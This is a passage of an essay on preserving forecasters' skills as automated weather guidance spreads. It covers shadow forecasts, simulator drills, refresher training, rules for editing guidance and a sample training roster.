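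Beginners can also learn from working with a machine. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help with their first 15 cancer cases correctly diagnosed 87.7% of later cases without it, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the opposite pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who didn't ask, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Trainee forecasters might do best to study past cases with the model's help and write their own drafts on shift without it.

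### Manual practice on live work

For more than a decade, aviation regulators have encouraged pilots to practise flying by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after data from airline flights showed an increase in manual handling errors. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the alert suggested practising when workload is low and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA (2013), also advised airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying and include them in their automation policies.

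Werfelman (2017) reports in *Maintaining Manual Skills* that the FAA asked airlines that year to encourage manual flying and let crews judge when it was safe, considering the weather, the time of day, the traffic and their own experience. The FAA also wanted airlines to teach this policy on the ground and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) includes manual flying in its broader recommendations.

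This advice rests mainly on evidence that unused skills fade, not on trials showing that airlines that follow it have better pilots. Flying by hand also does little for the skills Casner's pilots struggled with most, because a pilot can hold the controls while the computer still navigates. Similarly, forecasters get less useful practice from nudging temperatures on a finished grid than from working them out from observations and the expected wind and cloud.

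The main objection to manual practice is that it can make live forecasts worse, as happened in Australia's Northern Territory when forecasters changed good automated temperatures. Airlines limit the risk of manual flying by choosing easy conditions for it, so pilots get little practice in difficult ones. Forecasters have a better option, the shadow forecast, in which a forecaster works through one district by hand and saves the result while the service issues the automated guidance as usual. The practice doesn't affect the public forecast, and the service can score both versions the next day.

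A shadow forecast lacks the pressure of a real one, and forecasters may take less care over a product nobody will use. Scoring the forecast and discussing it with a colleague should help. The exercise mostly takes time, perhaps an hour and a half for a district, and someone else must watch the live weather meanwhile.

### Simulator drills

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service can practise with the Weather Event Simulator, which replays archived radar, satellite and model data on the displays they use at work. The data appear at their original pace, so a forecaster has to decide whether to issue a warning before seeing how the storm develops. Every forecaster can work through the same storm, which makes their decisions easier to compare than those from different live shifts.

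A trainer can use such a replay to prepare forecasters for each way that a model fails. The trainer can remove the guidance so that forecasters have to build a forecast without it, or insert an absurd reading to test whether they discard it quickly. Replaying a day when the guidance was plausible but wrong lets them practise catching errors that look normal. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) recommends similar stress tests for weather centres, along with regular operational and diagnostic work for their scientists, but doesn't measure how well these practices preserve expertise.

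Nuclear operators have the strictest practice requirements. US rules require licensed operators to complete back-to-back requalification programmes, each lasting no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. The programmes cover failures of instruments and power supplies. Many plants employ an extra crew so that one crew can always be in training. An operator who misses requalification risks losing the right to run the reactor, whereas a forecast office can cancel a drill when it is short of staff.

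Some evidence suggests that drills help in the process industries. *What should I do now?* reports that 24 trainee chemical technicians who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality made fewer errors and responded faster. In a second study, 45 people did short game-like exercises at work and then showed more teamwork skills. Both samples are small, and neither result shows how people would respond to a real, unexpected emergency.

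Drills don't easily prepare people for surprises. In 2013 Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator with a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. The pilots responded well when these events came as they had in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when the events were unexpected. Forecasters who know in advance that a session is about model failure also don't get to practise noticing one.

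Trainers can hide failures among ordinary cases and vary when they occur. They should also include days when surprising guidance was right, so that forecasters can't pass by always distrusting it. But if only one session in five contains a failure, a forecaster who does ten sessions a year will see only two. An office therefore needs some announced drills to practise recovery and some unannounced ones to practise detection. On a quiet shift, a supervisor could also cut off one forecaster's access to the best model for an hour while a colleague keeps it.

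### Refresher training

Some skills, such as restarting a plant or switching a forecast office to its backup data feed, are needed too rarely to practise on shift. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared ways of refreshing such skills. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which took about two hours. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about 30 minutes and a fourth had none. The following week, all four groups tried the start-up again without help.

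The practice group did the start-up four times with the manual. The test group did it once without the manual, after an appeal to save a small town's water supply. The rehearsal group did written exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order. Frank and Kluge repeated the comparison for three versions of the task. The table shows the average number of mistakes in the final start-up, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

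| Refresher | Fixed order of steps | Steps depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice gave the lowest figure every time, but some of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured practice because that group had four attempts and the test group had one, so it can't show whether practice is better than testing for the same number of attempts. Even the practice groups made more mistakes than they had at the end of their training, so one half-hour session slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

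The results for the version with changing conditions matter most for forecasting. Students whose only refresher was the written exercises produced less than one litre of purified output on average, down from about 350 litres two weeks earlier. The practice group produced about 106 litres and the test group about 160, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The same researchers had compared four refreshers in two earlier experiments with 68 people each. Practising the start-up and demonstrating it both preserved the skill. Written rehearsal and a knowledge test helped people remember the procedure, but they still became moderately worse at carrying it out. A written quiz on outage procedures would therefore be a poor substitute for practising the switch to the backup feed.

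All these participants were beginners who had learned a procedure a week or two before. Experienced forecasters probably forget more slowly, and there is no written procedure for recognising an unusual storm. A service can find out how often its own staff need refreshers by testing them before each session. Testing them only afterwards would not show how well they could have handled an outage the previous night.

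### Feedback and rules for editing

Volz's students did not improve when they practised without feedback, so forecasters need to see how their own forecasts turned out. According to Loveday and colleagues, forecasters at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology do this as part of their daily work, using dashboards that show how the official forecast, the automated one and several models performed over the past few days. They can choose a region and a weather element, find the stations with the largest errors, and look at the radar and pressure maps for that day. If an error seems tied to a particular kind of weather, they recalculate the scores over many dates to see whether it is systematic.

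The forecasters designed the first of these dashboards themselves. The Bureau also uses them to review major weather events, and teaches verification with the same system in its training for graduate meteorologists. The benefits it has measured are improvements in official forecasts. To help forecasters judge their unaided skill, the dashboards would need to score drafts written before the forecasters saw the guidance.

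Poorly chosen test cases can also give a misleading measure of skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment with 289 medical students, some of whom learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students later diagnosed 30 cases unaided, but the correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would look more skilled. A forecasting test that contained only severe storms would have the same flaw, as would post-event reviews that left out false alarms and quiet days.

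Feedback can also make forecasters timid if it punishes every large edit that goes wrong. Suppose the guidance is $e$ degrees too low and a forecaster raises it by $d$ degrees. The squared error falls by

$$e^2-(e-d)^2 = d(2e-d)$$

Adding three degrees to guidance that is four degrees too low reduces the squared error by 15, while fully correcting a one-degree error reduces it by only 1. If the guidance was right, the same three-degree edit increases the squared error by 9. The edit therefore reduces the expected squared error if the chance that the guidance is four degrees too low, rather than right, is above 37.5%. A forecaster could be wrong in more than half of such cases and still improve the average forecast.

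Evidence from business forecasting also favours large edits over small ones. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and two colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Larger adjustments to computer forecasts tended to improve accuracy the most, while smaller ones often harmed it. People probably made large changes when they had important information that the computer's forecast left out, and small ones because they felt they ought to do something.

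A weather office might tell forecasters to leave the model's temperatures alone if they would change them by less than two degrees, unless the change crosses a warning threshold. For larger edits, forecasters would explain why in a sentence. The office would score these edits in batches, grouped by reason, and forecasters would have to defend an individual miss only if their reasoning was careless. This rule should improve the forecast, but it reduces practice on ordinary days. Forecasters can make up for that by recording the small changes in their drafts without issuing them.

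### Displays that show inputs and weaknesses

When Techel uses the model that estimates how unstable the snow is, he always opens the physical simulation behind it as well and checks at several stations whether the snow layers look plausible. This takes time, but it checks the model and exercises his knowledge of snow. He could not do it if his display showed only the final danger rating.

Forecasters also need to know how developers trained a model. When the Swiss service compared its natural-avalanche model with radar detections, it found that the model was slightly late. According to Hartl, Techel thinks this is because the developers trained it on reports from observers, who often notice avalanches some time after they happen. With a note about this delay next to the model's output, forecasters would know to be suspicious of a low probability at the start of a storm.

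Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 US forecasters about prototype AI tools for predicting hail and storm type, and asked which features of guidance were essential, such as being able to see its inputs, failure modes and performance in past cases. The forecasters' trust developed over time, so a single training session on a new model is unlikely to be enough. The study concerns trust and did not test whether displaying this information keeps forecasters skilled. A crowded screen could slow them down, so the office might keep the main warning signs visible and put the rest one click away.

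### An example roster

The hardest objection to all these methods is that a short-staffed office has no time for them. *Minding the Weather*, in McCarthy's account, notes that investment in new models often comes at the expense of staff and training. If a service has already used all the time that automation saved to cut posts, asking the remaining forecasters to practise between warnings won't work, and the service has to schedule paid hours for practice.

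The roster below is for a hypothetical office of twelve forecasters, who each work about 180 eight-hour shifts a year. Three of them work each day shift, so each person has about 90 day shifts a year. The table shows a quiet day. The night forecaster keeps watch until 06:30.

| Time | Lead forecaster | Second forecaster | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00–06:20 | Drafts tomorrow's weather for six towns with the guidance hidden | Does the same separately | Does the same separately |
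| 06:20–06:30 | Checks yesterday's draft and guidance against observations | Does the same | Does the same |
| 06:30–10:00 | Opens the guidance, compares drafts and decides on warnings | Makes large edits and records the reasons | Proposes edits and explains them |
| 10:00–11:30 | Keeps watch | Advises emergency managers | Makes a shadow forecast for one district |
| 11:30–14:00 | Updates warnings | Reviews the shadow forecast with the trainee | Briefs users under supervision |

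Software picks the six towns at random and unlocks the guidance once all three forecasters have saved their drafts. The forecasters take turns at the shadow forecast, though trainees do it more often. In dangerous weather, the office cancels the shadow forecast and cuts the morning draft to five minutes, and each person writes down only the most important number, such as the gale's arrival time.

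Away from live work, each forecaster does ten two-hour simulator sessions a year. Six are announced drills with the guidance missing or wrong. The other four are replays that may contain a failure. Twice a year, everyone takes a one-hour test without guidance, followed by a two-hour refresher on whatever went badly. Forecasters also attend six one-hour reviews of past events, including at least two false alarms and one day when leaving the guidance unchanged was the right decision.

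| Activity | Hours per forecaster per year |
|---|---|
| Morning drafts and checks (90 half-hours) | 45 |
| Shadow forecasts (an average of 20) | 30 |
| Simulator sessions | 20 |
| Unaided tests and refreshers | 6 |
| Post-event reviews | 6 |
| **Total** | **107** |

This is about 7% of each forecaster's working time, or nearly one full-time post across the office. If the manager can't get that post, the smallest useful version keeps only the morning half-hour and the twice-yearly tests and refreshers, which take 51 hours, or about 3.5% of working time. If the forecasters then fall below the service's minimum standard in the unaided test, the manager will have evidence that 51 hours are not enough.
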